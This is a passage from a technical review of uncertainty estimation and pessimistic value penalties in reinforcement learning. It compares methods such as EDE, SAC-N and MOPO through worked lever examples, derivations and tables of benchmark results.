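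The grid also showed why the bias in the noise estimate matters. A second risk-averse agent, which used the variance of the learned quantiles instead of the covariance, took longer to settle on the safe path and fell more often before it did. This is probably because the biased estimate penalizes any poorly known action, including the steps of the safe path, which have no noise.

The second test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with ten training runs per game. λ was 0, so the test concerned only exploration. UA-DQN clearly beat QR-DQN, which in turn beat DQN and Bootstrapped DQN. At the end of training, UA-DQN still chose an action other than its highest-rated one 10–20% of the time. QR-DQN did worse when it took more random actions, so the ignorance estimate apparently helped UA-DQN choose when to explore.

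The auxiliary networks share the main network's targets, so they measure epistemic uncertainty about the current target, not about the whole return. In the earlier example of a well-known corridor that leads to a barely tried lever, their predictions would agree about the corridor. Clements and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that the estimate still helps an agent find actions it has seldom tried.

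### Exploring levels the agent has not seen

Jiang and colleagues applied the same split to environments that generate a new level for each episode. A given screen can occur in several levels with different values, and the agent doesn't know which level it is in. Seeing the screen more often doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so it counts as noise.

Their agent, EDE, has several heads on a shared network, each predicting quantiles of the return. It adds a multiple of the estimated epistemic uncertainty to each value. On Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, several copies of the agent collect data with different multiples. Over five training runs, EDE's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times QR-DQN's. On Crafter, a survival game, Jiang and colleagues changed only the exploration method of an existing agent, Rainbow, and its score across ten runs of a million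 steps each rose from 4.3% to 11.7%. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the environment, scored 10.0%, and a specialised network with far more parameters scored 12.1%.

EDE did significantly worse on test levels when it explored using total uncertainty (aleatoric plus epistemic) than when it used epistemic uncertainty alone. Two agents that explored using ensembles of ordinary critics also did worse than plain DQN on Procgen. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the critics' disagreement, but these agents also lacked return distributions, so the comparison within EDE is cleaner evidence that separating the two uncertainties helps.

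EDE's estimate of epistemic uncertainty probably includes some aleatoric uncertainty too, because its heads train on different random batches. In a noisy state, networks that keep adjusting to their own latest samples never fully agree. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have errors but note that even biased ones help exploration. That argument doesn't apply to offline pessimism, where an agent that overestimates its epistemic uncertainty about an action avoids that action.

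### Networks that represent distributions differently

*Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) combines C51, which learns probabilities for fixed returns, with QR-DQN, which learns returns for fixed probabilities, so that the ensemble's members disagree. The two representations generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs. In a preliminary test without rewards, an agent always took the action with the largest predicted variance, and how much it explored depended strongly on which representation it used. One network's predicted spread in an unfamiliar state can therefore depend more on the representation than on the environment.

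They measure disagreement with the simple Wasserstein distance, the average unsquared gap between quantiles. They prove that the error in an estimated value is at most the distance between the estimated and true return distributions. For the two networks whose data contained 47 and 53 payouts of 10, the distance is 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, which equals the gap between their values, so it shrinks as fast as the standard error. For the quantiles (1, 5, 9) and (3, 5, 7), however, the distance is 1.33 although the values are equal, so the distance also measures disagreement about shape.

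All the networks train toward a mixture of the ensemble's predictions, so they can agree on a target that is wrong. To correct for this, the agent learns a bonus that passes disagreement backward:

bonus(s, a) = disagreement at (s, a) + γ × (average bonus at the next state and action)

This adds distances, whereas the uncertainty Bellman equation adds variances. Like adding standard deviations, adding distances is safe if errors are correlated but gives too large a total if they are independent.

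The resulting agent, PE-DQN, did best in exploration on a benchmark of 468 small environments. It used 4 networks, while two of its rivals used 20 or more. On deep-sea grids with up to 100 rows, it roughly halved the median number of episodes without a reward. Performance dropped if all the networks used the same form or if the agent did not pass disagreement backward. In three versions of a 3D maze, only PE-DQN found the target object in all ten runs.

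Mixing representations causes a problem for pessimism, because the networks' predictions can't match exactly even with unlimited data. Suppose a lever always gives a reward of 4.2. QR-DQN can put every quantile at 4.2, but C51, with atoms at 4.0 and 4.4, has to split the probability between them, so the distance between the two predictions stays at 0.2. If the same thing happened at every step with γ = 0.99, the accumulated distance would approach 20. Zanger and colleagues show that using more atoms reduces this remaining distance. An agent that subtracted it from its value estimates would permanently penalise some actions for approximation error, which is neither noise nor ignorance.

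### Four requirements and four agents

Higher scores don't show that either estimate is accurate. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets out four requirements. First, an agent's epistemic uncertainty should fall as it trains longer in one environment. Second, the agent should learn faster when it explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty than when it samples from the return distribution. Third, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very unlike the training environment. Fourth, sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also give better results in new environments.

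They tested four versions of DQN. One used dropout and another used an ensemble, and both measured ignorance as the variance of the predicted means and noise as the average predicted spread. The third used deep kernel learning, in which ignorance grows with distance from the training data, but it did not estimate noise separately. The fourth, PostNet, estimates how densely the training data cover a state and treats that density as a number of observations. Each version was trained five times on each of three standard control problems, CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. To test the third requirement, they gave the agents random noise in place of the state.

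| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sampling from ignorance speeds learning | Yes | Yes | No noise estimate to compare | Yes |
| Ignorance is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling from ignorance helps in new environments | Yes | Yes | No noise estimate to compare | Yes |

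The failures in the first row matter most for pessimism, since a penalty based on those estimates would not have faded. The estimates may still have been right at some moments, because an improving agent reaches new states and its values grow, and both changes can increase real uncertainty. A log of fixed size from a fixed policy would be a cleaner test.

None of the four requirements covers whether the noise estimate matches the actual noise, and the ensemble's estimate probably would not. Its networks fit a mean and a variance to DQN's targets, which use an estimated average return from the next state instead of a sampled return. In a corridor that leads to the noisy lever, the target is nearly constant, so the predicted noise would be close to zero, although the true standard deviation of the return there is 4.5 if γ = 0.9.

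### A 2026 application to power networks

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses distributional critics to help run a simulated local electricity grid. The agent sets generator output, charges batteries and adjusts voltages, while demand, prices and solar power vary. An ensemble of critics with dropout gives several predicted return distributions for each action.

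The ignorance measure is the average squared distance of these distributions from their average, as in Clements and colleagues. The noise measure is the mean of the predicted variances, taken from the other split. In the example with quantiles (1, 5, 9) and (3, 5, 7), ignorance is 0.67 and noise is 6.67. Their sum is 7.33, more than the total variance of 6.67, because both include disagreement about shape. Zhang's definitions don't require the two to add up to the total variance, but the noise measure will rise in unfamiliar conditions even if the grid is no more random.

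During training, the agent adds the ignorance measure to values as an exploration bonus. After training, a conventional optimisation program takes over from the agent if the measure exceeds a threshold. Zhang compared the measure with four standard anomaly detectors on a network with 907 connection points. Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar episode above a random familiar one. The ensembles scored between 0.971 and 0.986, and the standard detectors between 0.967 and 0.977.

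That advantage is small. The ignorance measure was much better at identifying the unfamiliar episodes in which the agent performed badly. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the other detectors had slightly negative correlations. At the stricter threshold, the conventional program took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the excess cost from breaking the grid's limits in critical states. At the looser threshold, these figures fell to 61.5% and 88%.

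An alarm needs only a correct ranking, so these results don't show that the measure is the right size to subtract from a value. The design suggests that it isn't, because the training loss rewards the critics for predicting different means and the dropout rate is fixed. Both can maintain disagreement in states that the data cover thoroughly.

### Do the two estimates stay separate?

The most extensive test of separation comes from image classification. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled images. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, which the entropy formula described earlier splits into estimates of noise and ignorance. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 would mean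 that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation between the two uncertainties is unavoidable, since ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and the networks have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that separate tools can lower the correlation, as pairing a measure of distance from the training data with an ordinary network's entropy gave only 0.15. The distance measure did not correlate with disagreement among human annotators, which served as the measure of true noise.

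Other supervised studies disagree about which methods best separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that ensembles did best overall, while Flipout, which randomly perturbs a network's weights, estimated zero epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric estimates were unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) rates Flipout relatively well. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on three datasets and also favours ensembles. It suggests that collapsing epistemic estimates may cause entanglement.

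All of this evidence comes from supervised learning rather than value functions. Mucsányi and colleagues list their use of only two classification datasets and their focus on fully trained networks as limitations. Value functions seem unlikely to be easier, because their targets change during training and contain the network's own errors. But the correlations do not transfer directly, because correct estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in values should often be correlated. If an agent has pulled several levers 100 times each, the standard error of each lever's value is a tenth of the standard deviation of its rewards, so perfect estimates of the two would have a rank correlation of 1.

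The same objection applies to the score proposed in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. The paper varies dataset size and label noise separately, which is a better design than measuring a correlation across images. However, the score counts it as an error when the ignorance estimate changes with label noise. For a value, the ignorance estimate should rise with the noise, because doubling the noise doubles the standard error.

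*Ensemble-MIX* (2025), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, cites an experiment in which researchers added noise to an environment and then identified the noisy states from an ensemble's disagreement. The disagreement could reflect the noise itself, wrongly counted as epistemic uncertainty, or real epistemic uncertainty, since an average is harder to learn from noisy data. Only the second kind of disagreement would fade with more data.

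Direct tests would need environments with known answers. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides these for supervised learning, using 13 partly synthetic datasets whose true probabilities are known. A simulator could provide them for values. Doubling the spread of a lever's payouts should double both the noise and ignorance estimates, while quadrupling the number of recorded pulls should halve only the ignorance estimate.

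## Why subtracting uncertainty can steer an agent away from noise

The argument that pessimism turns agents away from noise has three premises:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value minus a penalty.
2. The penalty grows with a measured spread, such as the spread of returns or the disagreement among critics.
3. When two actions have equally many records, the measured spread is larger for the noisier one.

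The agent can then choose a steadier action over a noisy one that is better on average. The first two premises only describe the algorithm, but whether the third holds and how long the effect lasts depend on what the agent measures.

If the agent subtracts the standard deviation of the payouts, the noisy lever always scores 5 − 5 = 0, below the safe lever's 4. If it subtracts the standard error, which shrinks with more pulls, the noisy lever scores 5 − 5/√n after n pulls and passes 4 once n exceeds 25. Both penalties satisfy the third premise.

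A penalty based only on counts does not steer the agent away from noise. If the agent subtracts 5/√n from every lever's estimated value, where n is the number of pulls, levers pulled equally often get the same penalty, and the noisy lever keeps its lead of 1. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. It shows that, under certain linear assumptions, this approximates a penalty that for a simple table of actions is proportional to 1/√(n + λ), a formula with a small constant λ and no term for noise.

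### Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a penalty large enough that the true value is probably higher. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard version for an offline agent choosing among A levers. For payouts with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty on a lever with n recorded pulls is

√(2 log(4A/δ) / n),

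where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With two levers and δ = 0.1, this is 2.96 standard errors. The noisy lever then needs 220 pulls to overtake a safe lever whose value the agent already knows.

The multiplier has to be this large because the agent compares many estimates and picks the highest. Suppose a log also contains 50 bad levers, each with four recorded pulls. Each pays −2 or 8 with equal chance, so it is worth 3 on average. The chance that at least one of them paid 8 all four times is 96%. Subtracting one standard error, 2.5, from that lever's average of 8 leaves 5.5, so the agent still prefers it to the safe lever. With 51 levers, the formula subtracts 3.9 standard errors, which lowers the score to −1.8. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this mistake spurious correlation, in which a poorly covered course of action looks good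 by luck and misleads the agent.

The guarantee for lower confidence bounds has a short proof. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the true value. The best lever's value is at most its score plus twice its penalty. The best lever's score is no higher than the chosen lever's score, which is no higher than the chosen lever's value. The agent therefore loses at most twice the best lever's penalty, no matter how poorly the data cover the other levers.

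The same proof applies when the penalty measures noise, because after a few pulls the standard deviation of the payouts usually exceeds the error of their average. But it then guarantees only that the agent loses at most 2 × 5 = 10 per pull, and more data never lower that bound. With a penalty of 2.96 standard errors, the bound is 29.6/√n, which falls toward zero as n grows.

### Pessimistic value iteration

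Jin and colleagues extend the idea to environments with many states. Their method takes the bonus that online algorithms add for exploration and reverses its sign. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent first estimates the probability of each next state from the log. It then repeatedly updates every state and action to

r + γ × (estimated average value of the next state) − b,

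replacing negative results with zero. Here b is the penalty for that state and action, and the value of a state is the highest score among its actions. The next state's value already includes penalties, so caution about later states passes backward.

The agent has to choose b to cover the error in the estimated average. A Hoeffding-style penalty uses only the largest possible value, Vₘₐₓ, and the number of records, n. A Bernstein-style penalty also uses the variance of the next state's value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two are

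Hoeffding: Vₘₐₓ/√n

Bernstein: √(variance of next-state value / n) + Vₘₐₓ/n.

Suppose a steady action always leads to a room worth 4, while a random action leads to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0 with equal chance. Ignoring discounting, the random action is worth 5, and the variance of its next-state value is 25. With Vₘₐₓ = 10, the penalties are:

| Records of each action | Hoeffding, either action | Bernstein, steady action | Bernstein, random action |
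|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

If the estimates are accurate and the actions have equal numbers of records, the Hoeffding penalties cancel and the agent takes the random action from the start. Under the Bernstein penalty, it takes that action only once it has more than 25 records.

The Bernstein penalty is still better in general. Suppose the log contains only 20 records of the steady action and 10,000 of a different random action, which leads to a room worth either 6 or 0, averaging 3. The Hoeffding penalty lowers the steady action's value to 1.8 and the random action's to 2.9, so the agent wrongly chooses the random action. The Bernstein penalty lowers them to 3.5 and 2.97, so the agent correctly chooses the steady action, because 20 records are plenty for an action that always has the same result.

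*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a Bernstein-style penalty that decreases with the number of records, and shows that the resulting algorithm needs no more data in the worst case than the best possible method, apart from logarithmic factors. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) proves a lower bound of similar form for individual environments that also depends on the variance of next-state values. Even an agent that separated noise from ignorance perfectly would therefore have good reason to be more cautious about a noisy action than about a steady one with the same number of records.

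Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call the variance in the Bernstein penalty aleatoric and the factor 1/n epistemic. But the square root of their product is a standard error, which measures epistemic uncertainty. In a fully deterministic environment the variance is zero, so only the penalty's second term remains, and the penalty shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

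Subtracting a standard deviation can also lower an option's score when its best outcome improves. Suppose one record in 100 leads to a room worth V and the rest lead to rooms worth nothing. The estimated average is 0.01V and its standard error is about 0.01V. If the agent subtracts two standard errors, the score is about −0.01V, which falls as V rises. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) prevents this by never letting the penalty drop below a fixed amount divided by n. When the good outcome is this rare, that minimum sets the penalty, which then no longer depends on V.

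### What caution costs when the data are even

An agent can make many mistakes before its caution fades. Suppose it has pulled an unfamiliar lever 16 times and compares it with the safe one. The unfamiliar lever is either the noisy lever, worth 5, or one of the bad levers, which pay −2 or 8 and are worth 3. Both kinds have a standard deviation of 5, which the agent knows. The table gives the chance that the agent chooses wrongly.

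| What the agent subtracts from the average | Lever worth 5 | Lever worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 23% |
| One standard error (1.25) | 60% | 4% |
| Standard deviation of payouts (5) | over 99% | 0% |

If the two levers are equally likely, subtracting the standard error raises the overall chance of a mistake from 23% to 32%. Each mistake lowers the reward by 1 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would do better without the penalty. After 400 pulls, the agent that subtracts the standard error rejects the good lever about 0.1% of the time, while the agent that subtracts the standard deviation still rejects it almost every time.

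Yin and colleagues report a theoretical result consistent with this. If the log covers every reachable state-action pair, plain estimates without a penalty achieve the best possible worst-case rate, measured by how often the rarest pair appears. Pessimism helps most when coverage is uneven, as with the 50 barely tried levers, because it lets the agent rely on the well-covered part of the log. The third premise compares actions with equal data, where the statistical case for a penalty is weakest.

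### Why estimated values run too high

Many agents that can collect more data also use pessimism, but to counter overestimation. Their training targets use the highest value estimate among the next state's actions. When the estimates are uncertain, the highest tends to be too high, even if each is right on average, because taking the highest favors actions the agent has overestimated.

Suppose a room contains ten levers that each give a reward of 0 or 6 with equal chance, so the room's true value is 3. After 16 pulls of each lever, every average has a standard error of 0.75. The expected highest of the ten averages is about 4.1, so the agent tends to prefer this room to one with the safe lever. Ten safe levers would produce no overestimate. With the same amount of data, overestimation is proportional to noise, so it initially attracts the agent to noisy states.

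*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that the same bias affects actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, learns to choose actions that a critic rates highly. In two simulated walking tasks, the researchers compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes. DDPG, an existing algorithm, clearly overestimated its returns.

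Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the target:

target = r + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂),

where both critics evaluate the action that the actor would take next. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this can make values too low, but consider that "far preferable", because the actor avoids underestimated actions and so does not spread the error. They also note that the minimum favours states whose values the critics estimate with low variance, and regard this as a benefit because it makes policy updates safer. By 2021 the technique had become the default in most advanced actor-critic algorithms, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021).

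An agent that avoids an underestimated action may also fail to discover that it is good. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested this in an environment with one initial choice. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with eight actions, each giving a reward drawn uniformly from a range of width 2. When these rewards averaged 0.1, ordinary Q-learning found the better route fastest, helped by its overestimates. Double Q-learning, which uses one estimate to choose the action and another to evaluate it, settled on a worse policy. Maxmin Q-learning, which takes the minimum over several estimates, made progress toward the best policy but more slowly than Q-learning. When the average was −0.1, every method found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was the fastest.

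Taking the minimum of several value estimates can also help when rewards are noisy. Lan and colleagues added random noise to the rewards in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, without changing the average reward. With little noise, the methods performed similarly. As the noise increased, Maxmin Q-learning, which uses this minimum, remained much more stable than the alternatives. At the highest noise level, ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

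### Taking the minimum over critics

The minimum over several critics acts as a lower confidence bound. If the critics' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected minimum is about m − 0.56s for two critics and m − 1.54s for ten.

If the critics' spread matches the standard error, s = 1.25 for the noisy lever after 16 pulls. The critics all assign the same value to the safe lever, so its score stays at 4.

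| Critics | Multiple of s subtracted | Noisy lever's score after 16 pulls | Pulls needed for it to beat the safe lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 60 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 1.2 | 231 |

After 16 pulls, an agent with two critics chooses the noisy lever, while an agent with ten chooses the safe one. Each added critic therefore makes the agent more cautious, as well as making the uncertainty estimate more precise.

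All of these penalties fade if s follows the standard error. But the critics' estimates never fully agree if they keep shifting with each critic's latest samples. With the earlier constant step of 0.1, s stays at 1.15 for the noisy lever. Its long-run score is then 4.35 with two critics. With ten, the score is 3.2, and the agent permanently rejects the lever.

An agent can realistically use hundreds of critics. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) increased the number of critics in SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm, from two to N. The resulting method, SAC-N, outperformed CQL, the previous best method, which explicitly lowers the values of actions outside the dataset. Measurements with ten critics on a simulated running task supported interpreting the minimum of the critics' values as a lower confidence bound.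 Taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than the values of actions similar to those in the dataset, and the reduction closely tracked the critics' standard deviation.

On one dataset for the Hopper robot, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably. An and colleagues trace this to the critics' slopes, meaning how fast their predictions change as the action changes. If the critics' predictions for a recorded action are similar and their slopes are similar in some direction, their predictions for nearby unrecorded actions in that direction are also similar, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate by almost nothing there. Adding a training term that makes the slopes differ reduced the number of critics needed to as little as a tenth. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the need for large ensembles as a drawback of SAC-N. Adding critics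 to discourage unrecorded actions also increases the penalty on recorded actions where noise makes the critics disagree.

The right number of critics also varies between states, because overestimation depends on how many actions the agent chooses among. Lan and colleagues calculate the bias for equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ. With eight actions, one critic overestimates the state's value by 0.78τ, three overestimate it by 0.13τ, and four underestimate it slightly, by 0.06τ. A state with only one action has no overestimate to correct, and their formula gives an underestimate of 0.6τ with four critics.

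Lan and colleagues set τ = σ√(3N/n) for N critics that share n samples with standard deviation σ. The overestimate and the correction therefore both grow in proportion to the noise and shrink with more data. But where they don't cancel, the remaining error is also proportional to the noise, so a correction that is too strong leads to the most underestimation in noisy states.

### Small penalties over many steps

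When the agent subtracts a penalty inside the training target, the penalty affects every earlier state as well. If it subtracts b at every step, the total reduction P in a state's value is this step's b plus γ times the reduction at the next state:

P = b + γP, which gives P = b/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of b per step adds up to 100b over an indefinite task. Suppose the agent can either end an episode with a guaranteed reward of 4 or start an indefinite task that gives an average reward of 0.05 per step. The task is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, but a penalty of 0.02 per step lowers its score to 3, so the agent takes the guaranteed reward.

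As with the earlier ten-step routes, this total is right if every step has the same error of 0.02, but it is 14 times too large if the errors are independent. Fujimoto and colleagues show by derivation that errors in temporal-difference learning accumulate in the same way, so a small overestimate at every step can build into a large one.

Variance-based penalties reduce this problem without removing it. Suppose a route has 100 steps with equal, independent noise, and its total reward has a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 5 and a maximum of 10. Each step's standard deviation is then 0.5. After 10,000 runs, the standard error of the route's estimated value is 0.05. Hoeffding-style penalties of 10/√n at every step add up to 10, which is more than the route's mean reward. The main terms of the Bernstein-style penalties add up to only 0.5, because each depends only on that step's noise. Yin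 and colleagues' proof uses the fact that the variances of the individual steps add up to no more than the variance of the total return, so the penalties cannot all be large.

### Replacing the ensemble with a measured spread

To avoid training an ensemble, some newer methods subtract a spread learned by a single critic. In *Double Gumbel Q-Learning*, Hui, Courville and Bacon train a critic to predict both the value and the typical size of the error in its targets. For tasks with continuous actions, their agent subtracts a tenth of that size by default, and it outperformed several standard algorithms overall on 33 such tasks. They assume a deterministic environment, where variation in the targets comes from learning and changes in the policy. In a random environment, the same network would also learn the noise in rewards and transitions, so the penalty would no longer fade as training progressed.

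Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, penalises that noise on purpose, mainly to prevent overestimation. The algorithm, STAC, uses one critic that predicts the mean and standard deviation of the one-step target. It subtracts β times the standard deviation both when computing targets and when improving the policy. Özalp argues that online agents shouldn't use epistemic uncertainty for this purpose, because they need to visit unfamiliar states to learn about them. He also proves that, under certain assumptions, a large enough β prevents overestimation.

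STAC's penalty for the noisy lever would be 5β, so any β above 0.2 makes the agent prefer the safe lever, even after a million pulls. By then the standard error is only 0.005, so an agent that averaged all its data would have almost no overestimate to correct. The penalty is easier to defend for a network with a constant step size, because its errors stay proportional to the noise. With a step of 0.1, an agent choosing among ten copies of the noisy lever would overestimate their value by about 1.8 however long it trained. But if there is only one such lever, choosing the maximum causes no overestimate, yet STAC still subtracts 5β.

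Özalp reports that STAC becomes risk-averse in random environments and takes wider detours around a danger zone as β increases. If the noise there comes from the environment, further training at the same β will not shorten those detours.

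## Penalties in offline learning and which uncertainty they measure

STAC's penalty depends on the spread of the value target. Some offline methods instead learn a model of the environment from the log, train the agent inside it, and penalise uncertainty in the model's predictions of what will happen next. Whether such an agent avoids noise depends on whether its penalty measures the model's errors or the randomness that the model predicts.

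### A penalty for model error

Model-based offline learning has two stages. First, a model learns from the log to predict the next state and reward for each state and action. The agent then starts from recorded states, tries actions, and learns from the model's predictions. This lets the agent evaluate actions that the log doesn't contain, but it can also exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action gives a reward of 20, the agent learns to take that action, and no new data will correct the error.

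Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the rewards inside the model to prevent this. Their theory starts from an exact identity. Let G(s, a) be the average value of the next state according to the model, minus the true average. A policy's true return is then its average return in the model if every reward r is replaced by

r − γG(s, a).

An offline agent can't calculate G, so Yu and colleagues subtract λu(s, a) instead, where u is an upper bound on the model's error and λ converts it into units of reward. A policy's average penalized return in the model is never higher than its true average return. They also prove that the learned policy's true average return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the penalties the other policy would collect in the model.

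Noise contributes nothing to G. Suppose an action leads to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0 with equal chance. A model with the right probabilities predicts the correct average of 5, so G is zero. If the model instead assigns the better room a probability of 0.6, it predicts an average of 6, and G is 1. With more records of the action, the estimated probability approaches 0.5 and G approaches zero, although the outcome remains just as random.

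### The penalty that MOPO subtracts

The algorithm itself uses a different quantity. MOPO trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. The penalty is λ times the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that captures both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this one has no theoretical guarantee.

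MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, instead measures disagreement, as the largest difference between any two networks' mean predictions. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the imagined run ends in an artificial state with a low value. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a threshold because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

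The two measures differ greatly for a well-sampled random outcome. Suppose five networks predict the noisy lever's reward, which is either 0 or 10, and each trains on its own resampled log. Each network fits a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation both near 5. The means vary by about one standard error, and the largest gap between any two of the five averages 2.3 standard errors. The last two columns of the table show the lever's score after the agent subtracts each measure in full.

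| Records of the lever | Largest predicted standard deviation | Largest gap between means | Score with the first penalty | Score with the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.12 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 0 | 5.0 |

The agent that subtracts disagreement prefers the noisy lever to the safe one, worth 4, after about 135 records, while the agent that subtracts the predicted standard deviation never does. Lowering λ below 0.2 would change the second agent's choice, but it would also weaken the penalty for unfamiliar actions, which the agent needs. Some methods, such as 1R2R, penalise noise on purpose, but MOPO's theory gives no reason to do so.

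### MOPO's own comparison

Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with one based on disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any network's mean and the ensemble's average. They used two standard datasets of simulated robots and two tasks that require behaviour the data don't contain. In one task, a robot recorded only while running must learn to jump. In the other, a four-legged robot must run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. The table gives average returns. The last column shows results with the true prediction error as the penalty, which requires access to the simulator.

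| Task | Largest predicted standard deviation | Disagreement | No penalty | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed data | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 | 6,984 |
| Walker2d, mixed data | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 | not available |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 | 3,819 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 | not available |

On the standard datasets, the two penalties performed almost equally well. On each new task, the predicted standard deviation did better by roughly two standard errors, and both penalties did far better than none. On the jumping task, MOPO's penalty did as well as one based on the true error, and the agent scored well above the best run in its data, which scored 1,809.

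These results support the penalty as a guard against model error in these simulators. They are consistent with the lever example because the robots' physics is deterministic. A network that fits a bell curve learns a standard deviation that matches its own typical errors. If its mean predictions are off by 2 in either direction across a group of similar states, the best-fitting standard deviation is 2, even though nothing is random. In a deterministic environment, the predicted "noise" therefore measures how badly the model fits.

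### Six penalties and two tests

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such penalties track the model's real errors. They compared six, all of which an agent can compute from the same ensemble:

- MOPO's largest predicted standard deviation
- MOReL's largest difference between two means
- the ensemble variance, which is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means
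- the ensemble standard deviation, which is its square root
- the variance, across the networks, of the log-probability they assign to a sampled next state
- the divergence between one network's predicted distribution and the combined prediction of the others

The ensemble variance adds noise and ignorance together, whereas the local term of Luis and colleagues subtracts the average noise to isolate ignorance.

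In the first test, Transfer, the networks train on one dataset and predict transitions from other datasets, which different policies collected with the same robot. This checks the penalties on unfamiliar data, but not on the errors that an agent finds when it practises inside a model. The second test, True Model-Based, covers those. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model without any penalty and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They ran these policies in the model, recorded every penalty at each step, and then loaded each state and action into the real simulator to see what would have happened.

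The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over datasets, between each penalty and the squared error of the predicted next state. It omits the ensemble variance because that penalty did almost exactly as well as its square root.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, Transfer | Hopper, Transfer | HalfCheetah, True Model-Based | Hopper, True Model-Based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
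| Largest difference between means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-probabilities | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One network against the others | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties ranked errors about equally well, though the ensemble standard deviation did slightly better. On HalfCheetah, all three did clearly worse when the errors came from policies that exploited the model, and these errors matter most.

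When an agent subtracts a penalty, the penalty's size matters as well as its ranking. Pearson correlation, which depends on size, separates the penalties more than rank correlation does. On HalfCheetah in the Transfer test, it was 0.55 for MOPO's penalty, 0.62 for the largest difference and 0.64 for the ensemble standard deviation. Lu and colleagues found that many of MOPO's penalties were bunched at the extreme of their range.

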